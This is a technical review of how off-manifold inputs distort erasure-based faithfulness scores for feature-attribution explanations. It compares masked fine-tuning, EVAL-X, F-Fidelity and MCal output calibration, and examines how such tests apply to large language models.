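Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a classifier to exploit unfamiliar inputs. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the top-ranked words, or lacks those words. Complete texts go to the original classifier. For the other two kinds, the new classifier bypasses the original and returns whatever probability gives the best score.

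On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. For random explanations it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 LIME scored with the unmodified classifier. Performance on complete reviews stayed the same. Ordinary training wouldn't produce such a detector, but the experiment shows that a model can behave well on complete texts and still get almost any erasure score.

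Masked training constrains a model's outputs for texts with gaps because those outputs now affect the training error. But the gaps in training are random, whereas those based on an explanation are systematic. Hase and colleagues used real explanations to choose the gaps in the last round of training. The resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models, which suggests the models had not become robust. Using real explanations throughout training could multiply the number of computations by up to 1,000, and the explanations would keep changing as the model learned.

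### Masking anything from no words to all of them

Because a full deletion curve runs from a complete text to an empty one, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* trains RoBERTa on every degree of removal. General training for models like RoBERTa usually masks only 12 or 15% of a text, and ordinary fine-tuning may erase what they learned about the mask token. The paper's masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random.

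Across 16 data sets, masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on complete texts, but it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Training only on masked texts did lower performance. On two sets of artificial stories, masked fine-tuning of the larger RoBERTa model was unstable in up to three of five runs.

The researchers first tested the models with every token masked, the one case in which the right level of performance is known. Only the length of the text is left, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, and masked fine-tuning brought them up to it.

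For partly masked texts, they used a statistical test called MaSF:

1. Run the network on validation texts with random masks and record how each of its internal values is distributed.
2. Run it on a new masked text and calculate how extreme each internal value is.
3. Combine the results into one p-value for the text, then into one for the whole data set.

A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that some of the texts are off-manifold. The researchers applied the test to masks chosen by explanations, which could differ from random masks. Only masked fine-tuning kept the p-values consistently above 0.05.

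Passing MaSF is weaker evidence than it may sound. As the researchers acknowledge, the test can reject familiarity but never prove it, and it does not measure whether the model's answers are right. The validation texts also contain masks, so a pass means that an explanation's masks and random masks produce similar internal values. In a few cases MaSF contradicted the first check, flagging fully masked texts from one set of artificial stories although the model performed as well as expected on them. The researchers attribute this to the small number of almost fully masked texts in the validation data.

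They then graded explanations as in Recursive ROAR, but without retraining between rounds. Each score below is the area between the random-masking curve and the explanation's curve, in percentage points, so higher is better. An unsigned explanation ignores whether a word counts for or against the label.

| Explanation | SST-2 (film reviews) | bAbI-2 (artificial stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 28.5 |
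| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

The researchers conclude that methods based on occlusion, such as leave-one-out and beam search, are consistently the most faithful. On the film reviews, leave-one-out beats Integrated Gradients, but keeping the sign of the importance scores makes a bigger difference than the choice between these two methods. When the sign is kept, the test masks the words that support the label and leaves those that oppose it, which can push the model towards the wrong answer. On the artificial stories, the two methods are practically tied.

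Occlusion also has a built-in advantage in the test, because leave-one-out masks a word and records the effect, as the test does, and beam search chooses the order of masking by optimising the test's score. The researchers claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but they don't compare it directly with ordinary fine-tuning because they consider the test invalid for ordinary models. Their method also needs a model that already supports mask tokens, and they leave extending it to text-generating models for later work.

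### A separate model as the judge

Another option is to build a model only for grading explanations. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) does this to catch explanation methods that encode the answer in their choice of features. Its most striking example is L2X, which trains one network to select features and a second to classify from them. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit, but the first network had recognised the digit and passed the answer to the second through the pixel's position.

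The evaluator, EVAL-X, learns to predict the true label from examples in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Which features are visible therefore gives no information about the label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, EVAL-X approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$ for every set $S$ of visible features. In one check, its evaluations were similar to those of separate models trained on each set.

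The table compares each method's accuracy under its own classifier with its accuracy under EVAL-X. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, also trains its classifier on random masks.

| Method | Own classifier | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 of these X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. This is evidence that REAL-X's selections are more plausible to radiologists than L2X's. REAL-X's high score under EVAL-X is partly to be expected, because both rely on the same kind of training.

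Jethani and colleagues also used artificial data with 11 features, in which the last feature decides which group of the others determines the label. On the first of three such data sets, REAL-X always selected this deciding feature, while L2X selected it only 24.3% of the time. Yet their accuracy under EVAL-X was nearly the same, at 68.6% for REAL-X and 68.4% for L2X. The gap was clearer in how well the predicted probabilities separated the two labels (0.774 against 0.742, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). EVAL-X was much less sensitive to a missing feature than to a one-pixel code, which it reliably detected.

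Like ROAR's retrained networks, EVAL-X is not the model that made the predictions being explained. Hase and colleagues point out that its scores therefore may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the original model. Hsia and colleagues demonstrate this with a trivial method that returns the words in the review most typical, in the training data, of the classifier's predicted label, and uses nothing else about the classifier. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten of these words and 92.4% with 100, nearly equal to the original classifier's 92.5%.

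Hsia and colleagues treat these explanations as encodings that EVAL-X failed to detect. But words typical of positive reviews are evidence of a positive review, unlike the position of a pixel in L2X. EVAL-X's score correctly reflects that these words reveal the label, and would be misleading only if taken to show that the classifier had relied on them.

### Random removal within limits

*F-Fidelity* combines masked fine-tuning with a gentler form of removal. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model, which they call a surrogate, on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their features removed at random. To grade an explanation that names $s$ of an input's $n$ features, they remove a random selection of the named features. The number removed is

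$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n),$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction they would otherwise remove. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and an explanation names 512 of them. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the test removes only 102 pixels at a time, although half of the named pixels would be 256. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy, and a second version of the test removes features from outside the explanation.

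The limit keeps the number of missing pixels within the range used in fine-tuning, but their arrangement can still be new to the model. Pixels chosen at random from a solid region all lie inside that region, while fine-tuning removed pixels from across the whole image. Removing only some of the named features also makes the test less sensitive when several contain the same information, because that information usually remains in the others.

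To test the method, the researchers created explanations with a known order of quality. They added increasing amounts of random noise to a heatmap from an established method, producing six versions from intact to pure noise. A good test should rank them in that order. The table shows how well each test recovered the order for a ResNet by removing the top-ranked pixels. A value of 1 means the test recovered the order, and −1 means it reversed it.

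| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random removal and fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In three of the four columns, random removal recovered the order without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the recovery was still imperfect. Ordinary removal and ROAR both came close to reversing that order.

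These two reversals probably have different causes. Noise breaks up Grad-CAM's solid patches, and scattered gaps often damage an ordinary network more than solid ones do, so noisier heatmaps score better under ordinary removal. Solid patches normally have the advantage under ROAR, so their shape doesn't explain the result there, but mask leakage might, since noise would obscure any shape that reveals the class. The researchers also blame leakage, along with possible failures of the retrained networks to converge.

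When the tests instead removed pixels from outside the explanation, all four recovered the order in every image comparison. On film reviews, ordinary removal already recovered the order in both versions of the test, which left nothing to improve. The benefit was clearer on boiler sensor readings, where the correlation when removing features outside the explanation was 0.22 for ordinary removal and 0.86 for the combined method.

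Comparing a heatmap with noisier versions of itself is easier than comparing two different methods. The known order also depends on the intact heatmap being good. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the combined test detects noise, but weaker evidence that it would correctly rank Grad-CAM against Integrated Gradients.

### Correcting only the output

Sridhar and colleagues question whether the network needs any further training. Their method, MCal, works on the logits, the network's raw class scores. If $z$ is the list of logits for an altered input, MCal replaces it with

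$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. For example, suppose a brain scan with black patches gets a logit of 1 for "tumor" and 2 for "healthy", so the probability of a tumor is 0.27. If black patches generally favour "healthy", the correction might add 2 to the "tumor" logit, which raises the probability to 0.73.

To find $W$ and $b$, the researchers remove random features from many inputs and minimise the average of

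$$-\ln \operatorname{softmax}(Wz + b)_{\hat y},$$

where softmax converts logits into probabilities and $\hat y$ is the class that the original model predicted for the complete input. This objective is convex in $W$ and $b$, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky starting point. With $m$ classes there are only $m^2 + m$ numbers to fit. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of features removed.

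The MCal tests used a vision transformer on medical images, an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical exam questions, and decision trees on tables. The scores below measure missingness bias as the KL divergence between the class shares with and without feature removal, so lower is better. "Built-in" refers to a model's own support for missing features, such as ignoring masked tokens.

| Data set | No correction | Training on masked inputs | Built-in | MCal |
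|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
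| Heart monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight data sets. On the eighth, a set of brain scans, training on masked inputs reduced the bias about eleven times further than MCal did. The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because it had a separate correction for each fraction of features removed, while the other models were trained only on inputs with about half their features missing.

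The objective also pushes this particular measure down. At its minimum, the slope with respect to each constant in $b$ is zero, which gives, for every class $k$,

$$\text{average corrected probability of } k = \text{share of complete inputs that the model assigns to } k.$$

The KL measure compares the shares of predicted classes, so a correction that matches the average probabilities will usually bring those shares closer too. But if the logits for masked scans contained no information, the corrected model would always predict the most common class and the measure would stay high. The low values therefore show that the logits still helped to distinguish the classes, though they are only weak evidence that individual predictions are right.

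Sridhar and colleagues found that correcting the model kept accuracy on masked inputs similar or improved it, and did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model also had better sufficiency. But sufficiency tests leave most of a scan black, which pushed the original model towards "healthy". Correcting this should improve the score of almost any explanation of a tumor scan, including a random one.

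In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that a model's probabilities become unreliable on the altered inputs that explanation methods use, and proved that this lowers the quality of the explanations. Their method, ReCalX, also adjusts the outputs, but to make confidence match accuracy, whereas MCal corrects shifts towards particular classes.

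### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from MCal's success that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in the model's outputs. This is partly convincing for their medical models, because if missing features had destroyed the evidence inside the network, adjusting the logits could not have restored it.

The correction depends only on the logits and the fraction removed, so masks that produce the same logits get the same correction, whatever their shape. This matters when a tester compares two explanations. With two classes, let $d$ be the "tumor" logit minus the "healthy" logit. A correction based on this difference has the form

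$$d' = ad + c,$$

where $a$ is positive if the original difference still points the right way. Suppose explanations A and B remove equally many patches from the same scan, and removing A's patches gives the lower $d$. It will also give the lower $d'$, so A still scores higher on comprehensiveness, even if its only advantage is a mask that looks stranger to the network. Averages over many scans can change order because the correction changes the size of each fall, and MCal has slightly more freedom because it can weight the two logits separately. But it mainly removes the part of the off-manifold effect that masks of the same size have in common, and that part often cancels when a tester compares explanations.

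The bias may be harder to correct in some other kinds of model, as Sridhar and colleagues accept. Any linear correction of the logits is equivalent to a change in the last layer, and when Cai and colleagues retrained only that layer on heavily masked photographs, accuracy stayed far below what they got with full retraining. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, but the earlier layers probably lost much of the evidence too. The correction used by Sridhar and colleagues also risks overfitting when there are many classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would have about a million parameters to fit.

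### Which model the score describes

If a hospital deploys a classifier that was trained on masked inputs, the erasure scores describe the model in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* requires the analysed and deployed models to be the same, because a discrepancy could be dangerous. Applying masked training to a model already in service produces a changed copy that may rely on different features.

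In the two-feature example, the features are always equal, and the model $\sigma(8x_1 - 4)$ ignores $x_2$. During masked training, some examples hide $x_1$, so the copy learns to use $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is missing. Removing either feature alone then doesn't change the copy's output. In the original model, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 0.982 to 0.018, while changing $x_2$ does nothing. An auditor therefore can't use the copy to find out whether the original relies on $x_2$, even though the two models give much the same answers on complete inputs.

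MCal avoids this problem because the network stays the same and the tester can switch the correction off for complete inputs. But the score-inflating program built by Hsia and colleagues also matches the original model on complete inputs, so such a match can't justify a correction. The justification has to come from what the correction is fitted to predict. Counterfactual Training and EVAL-X are fitted to the true label, whereas MCal is fitted to the original model's prediction, which brings it closer to the conditional expectation that separates lost information from the off-manifold effect. Its scores measure how well someone could guess the model's prediction from what remains of the input. A feature that the model ignores can therefore receive credit, as with conditional Shapley values.

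These repairs also require access to the model. Masked training changes its parameters, and MCal needs the model's logits for both complete and altered inputs. Some companies that offer language models over the internet provide access to neither.

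## How does the problem appear in tests of large language models?

A large language model such as Llama or Mistral writes text one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything it has already written. Each step is a kind of classification, so testers can use the same methods as for classifiers. But with language models it is harder to remove input without making the prompt look strange, and harder to measure how much the output has changed.

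### What changes when the model writes text

BERT and RoBERTa learn a mask token during pretraining, and it was one of the two best replacements in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Most text-generating models are decoder-only, meaning they learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. They never learn a token that marks a gap. Fine-tuning could teach them one, but Zhao and Shan point out in *ReAGent* (2024) that this takes too many resources for large models, and that the explanation may then describe the fine-tuned model instead of the original.

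Removing words can also break the text just before the point where the model has to continue it. If a tester deletes two words from "The capital of France is", the model may have to continue "The of France", even if it can complete the original sentence correctly. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) reduces this problem in two of its three data sets by removing tokens only from the passage or review that the question is about.

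The tester must also turn an output of many tokens into one score. A common method keeps the original output fixed and measures how likely it remains. If $X'$ is the altered prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the original output, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, calculate

$$f(X') = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid X', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big),$$

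which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In a long output, this average can hide the effect of lost evidence. Suppose that removing a number from the prompt lowers the probability of one output token from nearly 1 to 0.01 and leaves the other 199 unchanged. The average falls by only about 2%. A strange-looking prompt that lowered every token's probability by 2% would have the same effect.

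The fixed output can also supply the missing evidence. Suppose a prompt says that Ana has 3 apples and buys 5 more, and the model writes "Ana starts with 3 apples and buys 5, so she has 8." If the tester removes the 3 apples from the prompt, the model gives the "3" in the output a low probability. But because the output is fixed, that "3" stays in place and keeps the probability of "8" high, so testing only the final answer would make the removed text look unimportant. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this indirect influence from the prompt through the earlier output.

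A tester can generate a new answer and compare its meaning with the old one, rather than hold the output fixed. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* to explain models whose providers return only text.

### How recent studies remove input

| Study | What the tester removes | Replacement | Random ranking among the methods compared |
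|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and Ewetz | Prompt sentences | End-of-sequence tokens | No |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Prompt tokens | Vectors of zeros | Yes |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Prompt sentences | None (deleted) | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Image regions and question tokens | Blurred pixels and padding tokens | No |

Deleting whole sentences from a list of facts probably produces the most natural of these inputs, because the result is just a shorter list of facts. A row of end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a question is much stranger. This token usually marks the end of a document in training text, so it may also weaken the influence of earlier sentences that the tester left in place. Padding tokens are unusual too, because the software normally hides them from the model.

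Yuan and colleagues also replace each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value reached so far. Their score therefore can't reflect any rise in the probability of the original output as the tester removes more tokens. Such a rise would suggest erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

One of the explanation methods that Walker and Ewetz compare replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and records the effect, as their test does. Sharing the test's procedure gave it no clear advantage over ReAGent, Zhao and Shan's method, which fills gaps with words that another language model predicts. In eight comparisons of the basic versions, the end-of-sequence method did better in five and ReAGent in three, always by less than 0.02.

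Jantsch and colleagues score a ranking of tokens by taking the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens remain and subtracting its probability when those tokens are missing. On a set of factual sentences to complete, a standard gradient method scored 8.69, hardly better than the 8.56 for a random ranking. Readers can't tell from the two studies without a random ranking whether a method failed in this way.

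Walker and Ewetz also graded explanations without removing anything. They added "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems, then measured how evenly each explanation spread its scores over the real sentences. Tracing influence through the model's earlier output improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons. The check avoids off-manifold inputs in the grading, but it assumes that the model relied about equally on every real sentence.

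Language models also make another kind of removal possible, because they define a probability distribution over text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the gap. For token $x_i$ in a prompt $x$ with response $r$, their score is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(r \mid x_{-i}, w)},$$

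where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without that token. The model predicts only from left to right, so they use Bayes' rule to take account of the words after the gap. This resembles Kim and colleagues' input marginalization, but the model being explained supplies the probabilities itself.

It also shares that method's weakness on predictable words. Because the original token is one of the candidates, the score can't exceed $-\ln p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$, which is about 0.04 for a token with 96% probability given the surrounding words.

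### Answers that survive the removal

A language model may still give the right answer after the tester has removed all the evidence, because it learned the answer in training. Suppose a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, and the user asks for the capital. If the model still answers "Paris" without the passage, the passage gets a low importance score. That score may be correct, but the model may also have been following the passage, and might have answered "Lyon" if the passage had said so. Duplicate information causes a similar problem in ROAR, but here the second copy is in the model's parameters, where the tester can't remove it.

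Memory lowers comprehensiveness, while unfamiliar inputs often raise it. The two effects can partly cancel and produce a score that looks reasonable.

Rezaee and colleagues gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a biography based only on those facts. They then deleted the facts that an explanation selected, generated a new biography, and used a separate model to score how well it supported a chosen sentence from the original. A lower score is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.512 after deleting the facts their own method chose and 0.652 after deleting random facts. They say deletion has a limited effect because models can write plausible text from memory.

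The scoring may explain part of this. The separate model can classify a text as supporting a sentence, contradicting it or doing neither, but Rezaee and colleagues discard the third option. A biography that omits a fact may therefore get a fairly high score. Their results for attention weights suggest that this happens. They delete every sentence with a positive importance score. Attention weights are always positive, so this should delete every fact. Yet the score after deletion was 0.859 for Gemma-2-9B, well above the 0.572 for their own, more selective method.

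Another of their scores measures the likelihood of the original sentence on a scale where 0 is its likelihood with an empty prompt and 1 is its likelihood with the full prompt. This subtracts what the model could have produced from memory. When they deleted the facts whose wording best matched the sentence, Llama scored 0.197 on this measure and 0.542 on the one based on meaning. Memory may account for some of the difference, but likelihood depends on exact wording as well as on facts.

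Even on this scale, an explanation that selects every fact gets a perfect result on both tests, scoring 1 when the tester keeps its selection and about 0 when the tester deletes it. Methods that select more sentences therefore have an advantage. A similar problem affects tests that remove only part of each word.

### Removing part of every word

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed a soft perturbation, which zeroes some of these numbers instead of removing whole tokens. If an explanation gives a token a score of 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps each number in its embedding with probability 0.9 and sets it to zero otherwise. The comprehensiveness test keeps each number with probability 0.1.

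Let $d_{\text{keep}}$ and $d_{\text{remove}}$ be the falls in the predicted class's probability in these two tests, and $d_0$ the fall when every embedding is zero. If the probability rises, the fall counts as zero. The soft normalised scores then simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{d_0 - d_{\text{keep}}}{d_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}.$$

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

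Zhao and Shan adapted the scores to generated text, where they found that the probability of one specific token was too sensitive. The version for generated text replaces each fall with the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions before and after the change,

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_j \big(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2},$$

where $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the probabilities of token $j$. The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. It counts every change in the predictions, including changes among tokens that have nothing to do with the answer.

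Zhao and Aletras argue that soft perturbation is more robust to distribution shift because it avoids masking whole tokens. But an embedding with half its numbers set to zero doesn't match any token in the vocabulary, and soft perturbation can put such a vector in every position. Deleting a word leaves an odd sentence, but one still made of real tokens. Soft perturbation is a form of dropout, a training technique that zeroes random numbers inside a network. BERT was trained with dropout at a low rate, so mild perturbation may be fairly close to its training conditions, but many recent large models are trained without dropout.

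The main evidence for the soft scores is that they are more often higher for a real explanation than for a random one. On BERT-type models, this happened in 52.9% of cases with Soft-NC and 39.4% with ordinary NC, and in 46.2% with Soft-NS and 34.9% with ordinary NS. Counting ties as failures lowers all four figures, but even the highest is close to a coin toss. The comparison doesn't show whether the altered inputs are more familiar to the model.

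### Explanations that keep more words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different fault in the soft scores. They use a version that zeroes whole embeddings, so each trial removes some words completely and leaves the others intact. If a prompt has $m$ words with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the sufficiency test keeps $\sum_i s_i$ words on average. A method that gives higher scores overall therefore keeps more words, which tends to improve its Soft-NS. In the comprehensiveness test, it removes more words, which tends to raise its Soft-NC as well. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two scores to get its final measure of faithfulness, so such a method tends to benefit from both.

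In an invented example, each word of "a truly wonderful film" restores a fixed share of the model's original output when the tester keeps it. Explanation A ranks the words correctly, and explanation B gives every word the same score.

| | Share restored | A's score | B's score | B's score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| truly | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
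| film | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Words kept on average | | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Soft-NS | | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

B wins although it says nothing about which words matter. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is a retention rate that is the same for all methods. With $\pi = 0.4$, A's scores stay the same. B needs $\alpha \approx 4.1$, which lowers each of its scores to 0.4, and A then wins. The correction preserves the order of the words. A score of exactly zero stays at zero, however, so a method that gives many words zero can't reach a high retention rate. Huang and Chan repeat the test at 19 rates from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

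The next table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM is their own explanation method, which combines gradients with attention. The two Soft-NS columns are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Explanation | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
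| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

The random explanation scored higher than all four established methods under the original score but came last after the correction. The original ranking had depended largely on how many words each explanation kept.

Across five data sets, every method beat random scores in average corrected Soft-NS, and no method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average corrected Soft-NC on both models, with 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. On Mistral, two gradient methods did slightly worse than random. Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses based on these same metrics, which gives it an advantage.

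Grad-ELLM ranks first of nine on Llama, but it falls to fourth without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Random scores got a strangely high Soft-NC of 1.888 on BoolQ, which means that zeroing part of the prompt changed the output, on average, almost twice as much as zeroing all of it. Lost information can't easily explain this, since a completely zeroed prompt contains the least information. A few prompts with very small values of $d_0$ may have raised the average, but either way, the average is a poor measure of importance.

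The correction equalises the number of words but not how familiar the altered prompts look, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the prompts may still differ from natural text. They ran a second version of the test that fixed the model's attention weights at their values for the original prompt, so that zeroing words couldn't redirect its attention. On Llama, Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh on average Soft-NC. As with layer masking in image networks, the ranking depended on how the network handled the removed input. Fixing the attention also changes what the test measures, because redirecting attention may be part of how the model uses a word.

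### How much missing input can the models tolerate?

Removing words at random gives indirect evidence of the problem, because the choice of words doesn't depend on any explanation. Huang and Chan removed tokens from prompts in steps of 5% until none were left. Averaged across these steps, random removal changed Llama's answer about 18% of the time on IMDb reviews, 29% on single sentences from film reviews and 23% on BoolQ. With two possible answers, a model that had lost all the evidence would change about half of its answers, so Llama still gave many of its original answers with much of the text missing. On both sets of film reviews, removing the words that Integrated Gradients or saliency ranked highest changed fewer answers than random removal did.

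Jantsch and colleagues used zero vectors to remove words from the same Llama model's input. After they removed words at random, the probability of the correct next token averaged about 84% on IMDb reviews, 51% on questions about a passage and 14% on factual sentences to complete. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, whereas a short factual sentence may become meaningless without one name. The factual sentences were also the only data set where the test could remove words just before the answer, so disrupting the text there may account for some of the difference.

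Neither experiment shows how much of the change came from lost information and how much from unfamiliar input. But Sridhar and colleagues successfully corrected a language model's outputs, which suggests that some of the change is a systematic shift. Comparing several replacements for the same missing words, as Hase and colleagues did with BERT and RoBERTa, would show how much the choice of replacement matters for newer models.
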